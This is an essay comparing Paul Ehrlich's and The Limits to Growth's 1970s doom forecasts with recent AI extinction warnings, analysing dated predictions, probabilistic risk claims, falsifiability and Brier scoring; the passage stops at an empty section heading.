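# Dated predictions and probabilistic risk claims in doom warnings, from the 1970s to AI

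## The comparison with the 1970s and the reply to it

Doom warnings are public claims that some human activity will or may kill much of humanity or end civilisation. Modern ones mostly concern technology and industry. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor traces their mass audience to the years after the First World War, when writers and politicians came to expect that the next war would destroy civilisation. Fear of nuclear weapons followed. Around 1970 the warnings were about population, food and raw materials, and since the release of ChatGPT in 2022 they have also been about artificial intelligence.

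The best-known warnings from around 1970 failed, and critics of AI warnings cite that failure because people of similar standing were making similar claims then. A common reply is that the two sets of claims differ in kind. The earlier forecasters made dated predictions, claims that a stated event would happen by a stated time. Those who warn about AI make probabilistic risk claims, which give the event a chance of happening, with or without a deadline. If the event has not happened by the stated time, a dated prediction was false, but when an event given a 10% chance does not happen, that is very little evidence that the estimate was wrong.

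### What the critics say

Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past panics over new technology, made the comparison at length in the spring of 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, had just written in *Time* that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI was the death of everyone on Earth. *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) opens with the words "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come" and suggests that a reader might take them for Yudkowsky's, before attributing them to Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968). The article argues that chess, Yudkowsky's favourite analogy for a contest with a superior machine, is a closed game that a computer can replay millions of times, unlike the world. It also blames Ehrlich's ideas for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, and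 raises the concern that a halt to AI research would prevent new drugs that might save lives.

The criticism most relevant to the reply concerns accountability. Stewart Brand, once a supporter of Ehrlich, asked how many years must pass without the world ending before a believer concludes that the reason for expecting the end was wrong. At 90, Ehrlich still held that his only mistake had been the dates. Pessimists Archive similarly asks Yudkowsky for the latest date at which he would admit error, and answers for him that he never will.

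Others had already made this argument. In an essay drawn from his book *Enlightenment Now*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker had grouped fears of overpopulation and resource shortage with newer ones about robots and AI. *Don't Pause AI Research*, a response in *Reason* magazine to the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month halt in training powerful models, lists Ehrlich's famine predictions among several failed prophecies and recommends skepticism about AI fears.

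Two events in 2026 revived the comparison. Ehrlich died on 13 March, aged 93, and obituaries revisited his record. Faster, Please!'s *America's worst public intellectual, RIP* recalls his 20 or so appearances on *The Tonight Show* between 1968 and 1981 and invites readers to imagine Yudkowsky with the same mass audience. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbot, and posted that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at the company, agreed and put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade". Marcus's *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) reproduces the post. Within days, Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) printed Coxon's words above a forecast of mass starvation that Ehrlich made in 1970.

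### Who makes the reply

In *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, Zach Freitas-Groff (2018) gives an early version of this reply in answer to Pinker. He argues that a long list of mistaken predictions cannot justify dismissing every such worry, and that a careful case for concern about AI grants that the risk has a small probability. He therefore asks for some resources, perhaps modest ones. As with insurance, it can be worth spending money to reduce a small chance of a very large loss, and the spending was not a mistake if the loss never happens.

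Freitas-Groff rests his case on the small probability and makes no point about dates. Landau-Taylor, a critic, observes that careful AI writers avoid giving a date. He notes that Yudkowsky declines on principle to give one, and that *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, added a statement that 2027 was only the single most likely year. He regards this as a weakness. The most scrupulous writers on doom, he says, speak only of possible scenarios, so nobody can ever prove them wrong in public. He adds that *The Limits to Growth* (1972) was also presented as a model and hedged, which, if he is right, makes the hedging as old as the failed forecasts.

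Other critics object to the probability estimates themselves. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), calls forecasts of AI extinction "better understood as prophecies" because each depends on assumptions that nobody can test. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, these probabilities, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast that policymakers see, do not come from a validated model or method. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), considers the dispute over figures a distraction and objects to how the AI industry has framed the question.

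The historical contrast is also untidy. Ehrlich sometimes gave odds, saying around 1970 that he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. An earlier forecaster, whom *Reason* quotes, spoke "as a mathematician" and put the odds at about three to one against human survival. Conversely, Hubinger's estimate has a deadline as well as a probability, and Yudkowsky once came close to a date when he gave children conceived in 2022 only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which they would reach in about 2027 or 2028. Sorting people by whether they name dates or probabilities therefore misplaces several of them, so it works better to break down each claim.

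### The four parts of a warning

A complete warning has an event, a deadline, a probability and a condition. For example, an engineer might tell a town council, "If nobody repairs the dam above the town, there is a 30% chance that it will burst before the end of 2030."

An engineer who warns that a dam faces serious trouble leaves the event vague, because a burst, a leak, a budget overrun or a closed road would all fit the warning. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gives a similar example from economics, a warning that some country "may soon be facing a currency crisis", which neither defines a crisis nor sets a deadline.

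If an engineer removes the deadline from a prediction that a dam will burst, the prediction can no longer be proved wrong. While the dam stands, the engineer can tell the council to wait, and a burst would prove the engineer right.

If an engineer says that a dam "could" fail before 2031, instead of giving a 30% chance, the warning is consistent with either outcome. Saying that the dam "will" fail makes the claim easier to test than the 30% figure does, because a dam still standing on 1 January 2031 would contradict it. A stated probability commits the engineer to more than "could" does and to less than "will".

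Suppose the engineer's forecast omits the condition "unless the dam is repaired", and the council then repairs the dam. In 2031 the engineer can say that the warning worked, and the critic can say that it was false. If the condition had been stated, both would know that the forecast no longer applied. But a conditional prediction goes untested if its condition is never met, and a forecaster can use a vague condition ("unless attitudes change") to excuse any outcome.

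People also misread what a deadline applies to. In 2018 the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg passed on a scientist's warning that climate change would wipe out humanity unless we stopped using fossil fuels over the next five years (reproduced in Wrong Speak Publishing's *The World's Wrongest Man*, 2026). On the natural reading, the five years were the time left to act, and the warning gave no date for extinction. The Hinternet's *On Doomerism* recalls that in 2023 her opponents pointed out that everyone was still alive, but survival in that year or any later one could not contradict the warning.

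The warnings in the critics' comparison divide as follows. The longer version of Ehrlich's sentence used here comes from a 1970 CBS broadcast in which he explained what he meant by "the end", as quoted in RealClearMarkets' *Paul Ehrlich Wasn't Premature* (2026).

| Warning | Event | Deadline | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich, 1970 | Utter breakdown of the planet's capacity to support humanity | 15 years | None ("will") | None |
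| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Everyone on Earth dies | None | "Most likely" | Someone builds a superhumanly smart AI |
| Coxon, 2026 | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | None ("could") | None |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everyone | Ten years | More than 10% | None |

Of the four claims, only Ehrlich's could be proved wrong simply by its deadline passing, as happened in 1985. Coxon's is the weakest as a forecast, and strictly it describes what other people believe.

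The parts of a claim also change as people repeat it. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline, which makes a much stronger claim than Hubinger's own. If the danger were spread evenly over his ten years, a 10% chance would come to a little over 4% by the end of 2030. The Hinternet credited the 10% to Coxon, and the epigraph in Issues & Insights changed his "could" to "can". A critic who checks the record in 2031 may well be judging a forecast that neither Hubinger nor Coxon made.

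### Falsification and scoring

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, and the philosopher Karl Popper treated this property as the mark of science. "The dam will burst before the end of 2030" is falsifiable even if it turns out to be true, whereas "The dam will burst one day" could be confirmed by a burst but never contradicted. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* charges that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book offers no theory that data could contradict. But a missed date refutes only the prediction that included it. Breakthrough Journal's *The Cruelty Is the Point* describes Ehrlich's hypotheses as falsified by events and his intellectual project as "invulnerable to falsification". Both descriptions can be true, because he gave up the dates but kept his outlook.

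No single outcome contradicts a probability strictly between 0 and 100%. If the engineer gives the dam a 30% chance of bursting, neither outcome proves the engineer wrong. Forecasters instead score such claims, usually with a measure that the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. A 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the event does not happen and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does.

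| Stated chance | Score if nothing happens | Score if the event occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

If "the end will come" counts as a 100% forecast, Ehrlich scores 1, the worst possible score. His even-money remark about England, a 50% forecast, scores 0.25, and would have scored the same if England had ceased to exist. Someone who gives AI extinction a 10% chance by 2036 will score 0.01 if humanity survives to 2037.

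That low score is not evidence of skill, since a forecaster who said 0% would have done even better. The Brier score is useful only over many forecasts. For events that happen one time in ten, a forecaster who always says 10% averages 0.09, one who always says 0% averages 0.10, and one who always says 50% averages 0.25. The accurate forecaster does best in the long run, but only slightly better than the one who always says 0%.

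For the same reason, one 10% warning that comes to nothing is weak evidence about the person who issued it. Events to which a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance happen a tenth of the time, so nine in ten of these warnings will come to nothing. If that forecaster issues ten independent 10% warnings, the chance that none of the events happens is 0.9^10, or about 35%. That chance first falls below 5%, the level at which many scientists would begin to doubt the forecaster, at the 29th warning.

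AI extinction can never be tested 29 independent times. If 29 researchers each give a 10% chance of it by 2036, a single observation in 2037 will settle all their forecasts. The critics' lists of failed prophecies look more like a long series of tests because they cover famine, oil and vanishing species, but most of the items are flat predictions, such as the forecast by S. Dillon Ripley of the Smithsonian Institution that 75% of animal species would be extinct before 2000. A run of such failures is good evidence against people who say a catastrophe will happen, but much weaker evidence against people who give it a one-in-ten chance, though it is a reason to ask how they arrived at that number.

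Scoring forecasts of human extinction has a further problem that more data cannot fix. If extinction occurs, nobody will be left to record the 0.81. Every recorded score will therefore come from the middle column of the table, where the lowest stated chance always gets the best score. The scoring rule normally rewards forecasters for stating their honest probability, but here it rewards whoever says 0%, even if the true chance was one in two and humanity was lucky.

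Harford describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasting as tying the claim to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Waiting works poorly for human extinction, because nobody would be left to check the result if it happened. Tetlock is now part of a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of different sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. Even the largest of these would leave people to check the forecasts. Harford thinks the smaller losses might well be informative about the larger risks. That depends on whether they share causes. Skill at forecasting accidents that kill a thousand people may or may not carry over to an event that has never happened.

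## The Population Bomb and Paul Ehrlich's public forecasts

Paul Ehrlich was known among biologists for his work on butterflies when David Brower, executive director of the Sierra Club, asked him to write a quick book on population that might influence the 1968 presidential election. Ehrlich and his wife Anne drafted *The Population Bomb* in about three weeks from his lecture notes, and it came out in May 1968 under his name alone. According to Charles Mann's Smithsonian article *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, for which he interviewed Ehrlich at 85, no major newspaper reviewed the book for four months. Sales rose sharply only in 1970, after Ehrlich first appeared on *The Tonight Show*. He revised the text in 1971, so there are two main versions of his forecasts, with important differences between them.

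### The flat claims

Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) began by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. It predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. This is a dated prediction of the strongest kind, because it also rules out the defence that the world heeded Ehrlich and so escaped the famines.

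Ehrlich's longer-range claims in the prologue were conditional, and he attached no dates to them. He wrote that growing more food would bring only a "stay of execution" without population control, and that the birth rate had to come into balance with the death rate "or mankind will breed itself into oblivion".

In the first chapter Ehrlich was more careful and set out two views of the food supply. If the optimists were right, the misery of 1968 would continue for perhaps two more decades. If the pessimists were right, massive famines would come soon, "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's". Most of the evidence so far seemed to him to favour the pessimists, and he thought it right to plan as if they were correct. This was a conditional prediction with a judgement about which condition held, and its latest date was a few years after the prologue's. Someone who read only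 the first page would have seen the pessimists' view stated as a certainty. Ehrlich was inconsistent even within the chapter, where he also wrote that mass starvation now seemed inevitable.

In the 1971 revision, which a reprint house reissued in 1975, Ehrlich changed several of these claims.

| Subject | 1968 text | 1971 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions starve | "In the 1970's" | "In the 1970s and 1980s" |
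| Minimum number starving to death | 3.5 million in 1968 | 10 million in each year of the 1970s |
| When far larger numbers will starve | In "a decade or so" | "Before the end of the century" |
| Period that will "probably tell the story" | The next nine years | The next nine years |
| New wheat and rice varieties | Hopeful, too early to evaluate | A decade or two of relief at best |

In 1971, three years after setting his main deadline, Ehrlich postponed it by ten years. He kept the claim that the next nine years would "probably tell the story," so that period now ended in 1980 instead of 1977.

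The rise in the minimum death toll comes at least partly from a different way of counting. Ehrlich took the first edition's figure from the Population Crisis Committee, an advocacy group, but in the second he cited a book by René Dumont and Bernard Rosier, who estimated that 10 to 20 million people would starve that year. He explained in both editions that such estimates vary so much because statistics in poor countries are incomplete and because starving people often die of diseases they catch when weak, so one count may include them and another leave them out.

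In 1968 Ehrlich wrote that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would feed itself by 1971, "if ever". He also quoted an expert, Raymond Ewell, who could not see how India could feed 200 million more people by 1980. Indian harvests then improved quickly, and the revised chapter omits both passages. Correcting a forecast is good practice, but Ehrlich kept the general claim that the Indian forecast had supported.

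### The hedges and the scenarios

Ehrlich hedged on the size of the disaster in both editions, writing that the exact scale and consequences of the famines were difficult to guess, "But there will be famines." That sentence alone was very likely to come true, since the world had seen famines in every recent decade. The prologue made a much riskier claim by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death. Defenders can therefore cite the first claim, because famines did occur, while critics can cite the second, because deaths on that scale did not.

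The hedge about the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice, is more substantial. Ehrlich identified the development that would do most to prove his forecast wrong. In the 1971 text he reported that even those most involved in it thought it could provide "only a decade or two" in which to stop population growth, a period that would end between 1981 and 1991. But he did not apply this hedge to the forecast in the prologue. If new crops could postpone the crisis until 1991, it was hard to be certain that hundreds of millions would starve before 1990.

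In the second chapter, Ehrlich sketched the next fifteen years through scenarios, invented sequences of events meant to help people think about the future. In the first scenario, a war in Thailand escalates in 1973 until China explodes five nuclear devices off the American west coast and the fallout kills more than 100 million Americans. The second scenario ends in a nuclear war in 1980 that makes the northern two-thirds of the Earth uninhabitable and eventually leaves cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors.

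Ehrlich presented the third scenario as a cheerful one. In 1974 the American government realises that most of Asia, Africa and South America cannot become self-sufficient in food. It withdraws its troops from Vietnam and Thailand, introduces moderate rationing at home, and stops sending food to India, Egypt and other countries it considers beyond hope. A fictional Pope Pius XIII approves abortion and contraception. Famine and food riots sweep Asia, the central governments of China and India disappear, and most of Africa and South America suffers hunger and local wars. The richer countries plan a joint programme of population control and farm development for selected regions, to start in 1985, when they expect "the major die-back" to be over. Perhaps half a billion people starve. The programme's target is a world population of two billion in 2025, about a quarter of the actual population that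 year.

Ehrlich told readers that his scenarios were "just possibilities, not predictions" and that none would come true as stated, but in the same sentence he said they described "the kinds of disasters that will occur as mankind slips into the famine decades". The disclaimer therefore covers details such as the war in Thailand and the invented pope, but not the famines. He then challenged readers to write a more optimistic scenario than the third, and ruled out any that began with aliens bringing food parcels. This amounts to a prediction, though Ehrlich did not state it as one, because if nothing more hopeful than the third scenario is believable, readers should expect at least half a billion deaths by about 1985.

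Later readers seem to have read different scenarios with later dates. According to EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published*, the scenarios include food rationing in the United States by 1984 and a fever that kills 120 million people. The 1968 chapter has no such fever and does not mention 1984.

### The odds of action and the wager

In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich gave a probability that Americans would act on his proposals, but not a probability of famine. He wanted a powerful federal Department of Population and Environment, strict limits on pesticides, and American pressure for population control abroad. He expected readers to object that Americans would do none of this, and he was inclined to agree. He suggested letter-writing and local action groups to raise the chance of action "from, say, one in a thousand to one in a hundred".

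If those measures had been the only way to balance births and deaths, and imbalance led to oblivion, Ehrlich's odds against governments adopting them would put the chance of catastrophe between 99% and 99.9%. They were not the only way. Null (2015), in *What Paul Ehrlich Missed (and Still Does)*, points out that fertility in Latin America, North Africa and Asia has fallen to near or below two children per woman, and attributes the fall to people choosing smaller families once they had the choice and the means. Ehrlich had written in 1971 that there was "no sign" of a move to low birth rates in most poor countries. His estimate that governments would not adopt his programme may have been quite reasonable, but he was wrong to treat the programme as the only way to avoid catastrophe.

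The last chapter of *The Population Bomb* is titled "What if I'm wrong?" Ehrlich thought this highly unlikely, but he offered a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safer to believe in God because a believer loses nothing if God does not exist. If his forecast was right, he wrote, action would save the world, and if it was wrong, people would still be "better fed, better housed, and happier". Freitas-Groff's comparison of precaution with insurance has the same structure, but insurance requires a premium, and Ehrlich assumed that his measures would have no downside.

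His own proposals show why that was wrong. He endorsed a version of the triage policy that William and Paul Paddock's *Famine—1975!* adapted from military medicine, under which the United States would stop sending food to countries judged too far behind to save, probably including India. If India could recover, that policy would kill people whom food aid would have kept alive. He also argued that Washington should have pressed India to carry out a proposal to sterilise all men with three or more children, which he called "coercion in a good cause".

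Mann reports in Smithsonian magazine that India sterilised more than eight million people in 1975 alone, and that many states required sterilisation for access to water, ration cards or medical care. Ehrlich had not advocated this brutality and did not accept responsibility for it. The abuses show that acting on a mistaken forecast could do great harm. If he had put the chance of mass famine at, say, 60%, he would have had to ask whether such measures were worth taking when there was a 40% chance that they were unnecessary.

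### Statements to reporters and broadcasters

Ehrlich's statements outside the book were often more extreme, and several had dates. In August 1969 he told *The New York Times* that "unless we are extremely lucky, everybody will disappear in a cloud of blue steam" in 20 years. The only evidence for such luck is survival, so anyone still alive in 1989 could be told that humanity had been extremely lucky. The remark makes better sense as a rough probability than as a condition. If "extremely lucky" means one chance in ten, he was saying there was a 90% chance that everyone would disappear within two decades.

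A magazine article of the same year said that most of the people who would die in "the greatest cataclysm in the history of man" were already alive. Some people born by 1969 will live past 2060, so the claim cannot yet be ruled out, although readers at the time probably expected the cataclysm much sooner.

The date of Ehrlich's best-known remark, that "the end will come" sometime in the next 15 years, is uncertain. Mann places the CBS interview in 1970, but Retro Report, which makes documentaries about past news stories, dates the clip to 1 January 1979 in its transcript. The 15 years therefore ended in either 1985 or 1994, and the forecast was wrong in both cases.

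Ehrlich also said he would take even money that England would not exist in the year 2000. In a column republished by the Pulitzer Center, Clyde Haberman of *The New York Times* reported this as a forecast that the odds were "fair". The remark gives an event, a deadline and a probability, as defenders of AI warnings recommend.

| Claim | Deadline | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions starve (1968 text) | End of 1979 | 100%, reading "will" as certain | 1 |
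| Everybody disappears | 1989 | 90%, if "extremely lucky" means one in ten | 0.81 |
| "The end will come" | 1985 or 1994 | 100% | 1 |
| England does not exist | 2000 | 50% | 0.25 |

The forecast about England gets the best score of the four, but any 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens. England's survival is only modest evidence against Ehrlich, even though 50% was far too high for a country with no obvious way to disappear in 30 years. Suppose a rival had given England a 1% chance of disappearing. The rival assigned a probability of 0.99 to what happened and Ehrlich assigned 0.5, so the outcome favours the rival by about two to one. Someone who had trusted both equally beforehand should now put about two-thirds of their confidence in the rival.

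The forecasts in the four rows all rest on Ehrlich's belief that industrial civilisation was about to exhaust its food supply or poison its environment. If that belief was wrong, they would probably all fail together, so they are not four independent failures. Critics who list dozens of his missed forecasts are largely counting the same mistake many times. It was still a serious mistake, and he stated the forecasts that followed from it with great confidence.

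### What happened to food and death rates

The claim about the world death rate gives the clearest test, because it does not depend on how anyone classifies a death. According to *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*, a hostile obituary in Reason, the rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 per 1,000 in 2023. "Hundreds of millions" of extra deaths means at least 200 million, or 20 million a year over the 1970s. In a world of about four billion people, that would have raised the annual death rate from 12 to about 17 per 1,000, an increase that would have been unmistakable in the statistics.

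Mann lists famines in India, Bangladesh, Cambodia, and West and East Africa in the 1970s, and Ehrlich cited such cases against the charge that nothing he warned of had come true. Mann reports a widely accepted count by the British economist Stephen Devereux of four to five million starvation deaths in the decade, most of them due to warfare. The minimum forecast in Ehrlich's prologue is at least 40 times higher. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward had killed tens of millions around 1960, so famine killed far fewer people in the decade Ehrlich expected to be the worst in history than in the decade before his book.

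Chronic hunger also declined, at least as a share of the population. Mann cites UN Food and Agriculture Organization figures of about one person in four in 1968 and about one in ten half a century later. Reason gives 37% of people in developing countries for 1969–71 and 8.2% for 2024. The two series cover different populations, so they aren't directly comparable, but both fell steeply while the number of people more than doubled. Mann credits improved seeds, fertilisers and drip irrigation.

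### The defence of 2009

In 2009 Paul and Anne Ehrlich published a reply to their critics, *The Population Bomb Revisited*. They argued that people had misread the book's scenarios as predictions, accepted that the timing had been wrong, and pointed to some 300 million deaths from hunger and related causes since 1968.

In the Retro Report film, Ehrlich complained that critics "look at these little stories" and conclude that he was wrong. The complaint is partly fair. Haberman's column, for example, lists among Ehrlich's forecasts that 65 million Americans would starve. That figure comes from an imaginary history, looking back from the year 2000, that he wrote for *The Progressive* in 1970. He told Mann that if he could go back he would leave the scenarios out of the book. But he did not present the prologue as a scenario, and the CBS remark was not one either, so a critic can ignore all three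 stories and still conclude from the book's first page that he was wrong.

Admitting that the timing was wrong concedes a large part of the 1968 claim, because Ehrlich explained at length in the text why he was talking about the next nine years and not the next 900. Without the deadline, the claim is only that a growing population will at some point outrun its food supply unless something changes. Hardly anyone would dispute that, and Malthus had argued something similar in 1798. The claim without a deadline would not have justified telling the United States to stop feeding India.

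The prologue was about people who "starve to death" in famines, but the figure of 300 million deaths also includes people whom hunger made vulnerable to disease. The wider count is legitimate, and Ehrlich had explained in 1968 why a narrow one misses deaths. Malnutrition also still kills very many people. A historian who partly defends Ehrlich in The Conversation put deaths among young children in 2018 at about 8,500 a day, or roughly three million a year. But a forecaster has to use the same count when making a prediction and when judging it.

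If the wider count applies, the forecast is much less informative. Dumont and Rosier's estimate was already 10 to 20 million deaths a year when Ehrlich cited it. At that rate, 200 to 400 million people would die in the 1970s and 1980s. The revised prologue would then have come true even if hunger had stayed as it was, which was the optimists' view in the 1968 edition. That outcome would not have raised the world death rate.

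Even if all 300 million deaths belong in the total, the figure is also below the book's forecast. It averages about 7.3 million a year over the 41 years from 1968 to 2009, during which the population nearly doubled. In the revised edition, Ehrlich forecast at least 10 million deaths in every year of the 1970s and far more before the end of the century.

### From dates to odds

In January 2013 the Ehrlichs published a paper for the Royal Society in London, *Can a Collapse of Global Civilization Be Avoided?* They answered that collapse in this century could be avoided but that the odds of avoiding it seemed small. This forecast differed from the 1968 one in more than its date. The event was now the collapse of civilisation, from causes that included climate change and crop failure. The deadline was nearly ninety years away instead of about ten, and the Ehrlichs wrote of odds, though without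 a number, instead of what "will" happen. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, nonetheless charged that "only the dates have changed" since 1968.

Here Ehrlich kept much the same outlook but moved from dated predictions to something close to a probabilistic risk claim. The new form was more honest about uncertainty, but the outcome will not be known until long after the authors' deaths. Nobody can tell from the wording alone whether he had become a better forecaster or had only stopped giving dates that others could check; that requires seeing what changed in his reasoning. The 2013 paper covers more causes and has more evidence about climate, but Ehrlich did not treat the failure of the food forecast as a reason for much lower confidence. In a 2015 interview that Null quotes, he said that his language "would be even more apocalyptic today". In 2018 he told *The Guardian* that the collapse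 of civilisation was a near certainty within decades.

Ehrlich's explanation for why the famines he predicted had not happened also became more flexible. In 1971 he said the Green Revolution could delay them by a decade or two. Nearly half a century later, he described the fall in hunger to Mann as a lucky, temporary reprieve that had lasted a generation. He still thought population growth was much more likely to end through a rise in the death rate than a fall in the birth rate. Mann had met many researchers who shared Ehrlich's worry about feeding the world without massive environmental damage, but he could not recall one who thought failure was even probable.

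When Ehrlich died in March 2026, some obituaries called his forecasts "premature", and a RealClearMarkets column with the word in its title objected. Reason's obituary said instead that he had died without seeing any of his prophecies of doom come true. Calling the prologue's forecast premature assumes that hundreds of millions will still starve, which is the point in dispute, and ignores the forecast's deadline.

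Ehrlich's prediction that the world death rate must rise substantially means little without a deadline, because the rate could rise that much in a world where people grew old and nobody starved. In a population of constant size and age structure, the yearly death rate equals one divided by life expectancy. If the world's population stops growing and people live to 80 on average, the rate will settle at 1/80, or 12.5 per 1,000. That is more than 50% above today's rate and slightly above the 1968 rate.

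## The Limits to Growth and its computer runs

In March 1972, four years after *The Population Bomb*, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *The Limits to Growth*, which warned of similar dangers. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote it as a report to the Club of Rome, an informal association of industrialists, scientists and officials that the Italian manager Aurelio Peccei had first gathered in 1968. The Volkswagen Foundation paid for the research, and Dennis Meadows directed a team of 17. Ehrlich had worked from lecture notes, but the MIT team built a computer model of the world and stated their main finding as a conditional prediction.

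### The main conclusion

*The Limits to Growth* draws three conclusions. The first is that if the "present growth trends" in population, industry, pollution, food output and the use of resources do not change, the planet will reach its limits to growth at some point in the next hundred years. The "most probable result" would be "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline in both population and industrial capacity".

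*The Limits to Growth* says without qualification that growth "will" reach its limits by 2072 if the condition holds. It calls the decline that follows the "most probable" result, but gives no number for that probability. Strictly, it also sets no deadline for the decline, although most readers would expect one to come soon after the limits were reached.

The other two conclusions of *The Limits to Growth* were that people could change the trends and reach a stable state that met everyone's basic needs, and that starting early would improve their chances. Ehrlich, by contrast, had written that no crash programme could prevent the famines he forecast.

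Whether the forecast still applies depends on how one reads its condition. If "growth trends" means rates of growth, the condition has already failed. World population was growing by about 2.1% a year in 1970, and at that rate 3.5 billion people would have become about 11 billion by 2026, compared with an actual figure of a little over 8 billion. But *The Limits to Growth* also describes its assumption as "no major change in the present system", and in its model birth rates fall as countries industrialise. On that reading, slower population growth is part of the present system, and the condition may still hold.

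### How the model works

The model, World3, is a set of equations based on system dynamics, a method Jay Forrester had developed at MIT for simulating systems whose parts affect one another, often after a delay. It tracks five main quantities: population, capital, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. It treats the world as one unit, without countries, trade or wars, and uses an average population, a single generalised resource and one class of long-lived pollutants. The computer starts from values for 1900 and calculates forward to 2100.

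Two loops produce the growth. More people have more children, who later have children themselves, and factories produce machines that go into more factories. Deaths and machine wear counteract these loops. The five quantities also affect one another. Factories use up resources and release pollution, pollution cuts harvests and shortens lives, and food shortages raise the death rate. Rising income leads people to want fewer children, but only after a generation or two.

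Delays explain why growth in the model overshoots its limits. Randers and Dennis Meadows illustrated this with a smaller model of the pesticide DDT. If farmers had begun to cut their use in 1970 and stopped in 2000, the amount of DDT in fish would still have risen for 11 years and would not have returned to its 1970 level until 1995. Population can likewise keep growing for as long as 70 years after families shrink to replacement size, because so many people are still young. A society that reacts only to visible damage will have passed the limit by the time it acts, and the overshoot can lower the limit, for example by eroding farmland.

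For the standard run, the team assumed no great change in human values or in how population and capital had interacted over the previous hundred years. In the simulation, industry grows until it needs an enormous flow of raw materials. As the best deposits run out, mining takes a larger share of capital, which leaves less for new factories. Eventually investment cannot replace worn-out machinery, and industry shrinks. Farming and medicine shrink with it, because they depend on fertiliser, fuel and equipment. Population keeps rising for a while, then falls as the death rate climbs.

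The team then relaxed one limit after another.

| Run | What the team assumed | What ends growth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No major change; resources for 250 years at 1970 rates of use | Scarce resources |
| Doubled resources | Twice the original stock | Pollution |
| "Unlimited" resources | Doubled stock, plus recycling that cuts the need for new materials to a quarter | Pollution |
| Pollution control | "Unlimited" resources, plus pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Shortage of farmland |
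| Higher yields | Pollution control, plus doubled harvests per hectare | Pollution |
| All technologies | Higher yields, plus perfect voluntary birth control | Eroded land, scarce resources and pollution together |
| Stabilised world | Technology, plus births held equal to deaths from 1975 and constant capital from 1990 | Policy; no collapse by 2100 |

Doubling the resources helped so little because use was growing exponentially. A few more years of growth used up the extra stock, and the larger industry it supported released more pollution. Every run except the stabilised one assumes that people will let population and capital grow as far as they can, and that technology will bring only limited improvements. The collapse therefore depends more on these two assumptions than on any single estimate of reserves.

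### Disclaimers and dates

The Limits to Growth repeatedly warned readers against taking dates from its graphs. It said that "these graphs are not exact predictions" and later that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction". The authors left out the vertical scales and kept the time axis vague. They did not expect the real world to follow the curves, especially after a collapse began, because people would then change their behaviour in ways the model does not represent. They claimed validity for each run only up to the point where growth ends.

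*The Limits to Growth* became famous for the falling half of each curve in its computer runs, but it did not vouch for that part.

*The Limits to Growth* is far more confident about the general pattern. It compares the model to throwing a ball into the air. Nobody can say exactly how high the ball will go without detailed measurements, but anyone can say that it will rise, slow down and fall. The book also says that, without a major change, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". So its disclaimers apply to the numbers and the timing, but not to the claim of overshoot and decline. Ehrlich's disclaimer about his scenarios had worked in the same way.

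Landau-Taylor is therefore right that the book hedged long before AI warnings did, but it also included dates. Its introduction opens with a 1969 statement by U Thant, then Secretary-General of the United Nations, that UN members had "perhaps ten years left" to form a global partnership on arms, population and the environment. The ten years were the time left to act, as in the climate warning that Thunberg passed on, and U Thant gave no date for a disaster.

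*The Limits to Growth* itself made some claims with deadlines earlier than 2072. It predicted "a desperate land shortage before the year 2000" if population growth and the land needed per person stayed as they were. Harvests per hectare rose, which reduced the land needed per person, so that condition failed too. When the stabilising policies started in 2000 instead of 1975, the model produced food and resource shortages before 2100. If the model was right, it was no longer safe to wait until 2000 to begin.

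Other dated figures came from outside experts, and the book reproduced them with few qualifications. It gave an expected world population of 7 billion in 2000, but the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Its forecast of 380 parts per million of atmospheric carbon dioxide was close to the measured figure of about 370. Its forecast of more than 900,000 megawatts of American nuclear capacity was about nine times the actual figure. World3 produced none of these numbers, but readers in 1972 would have seen them alongside its graphs.

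### The copper calculation

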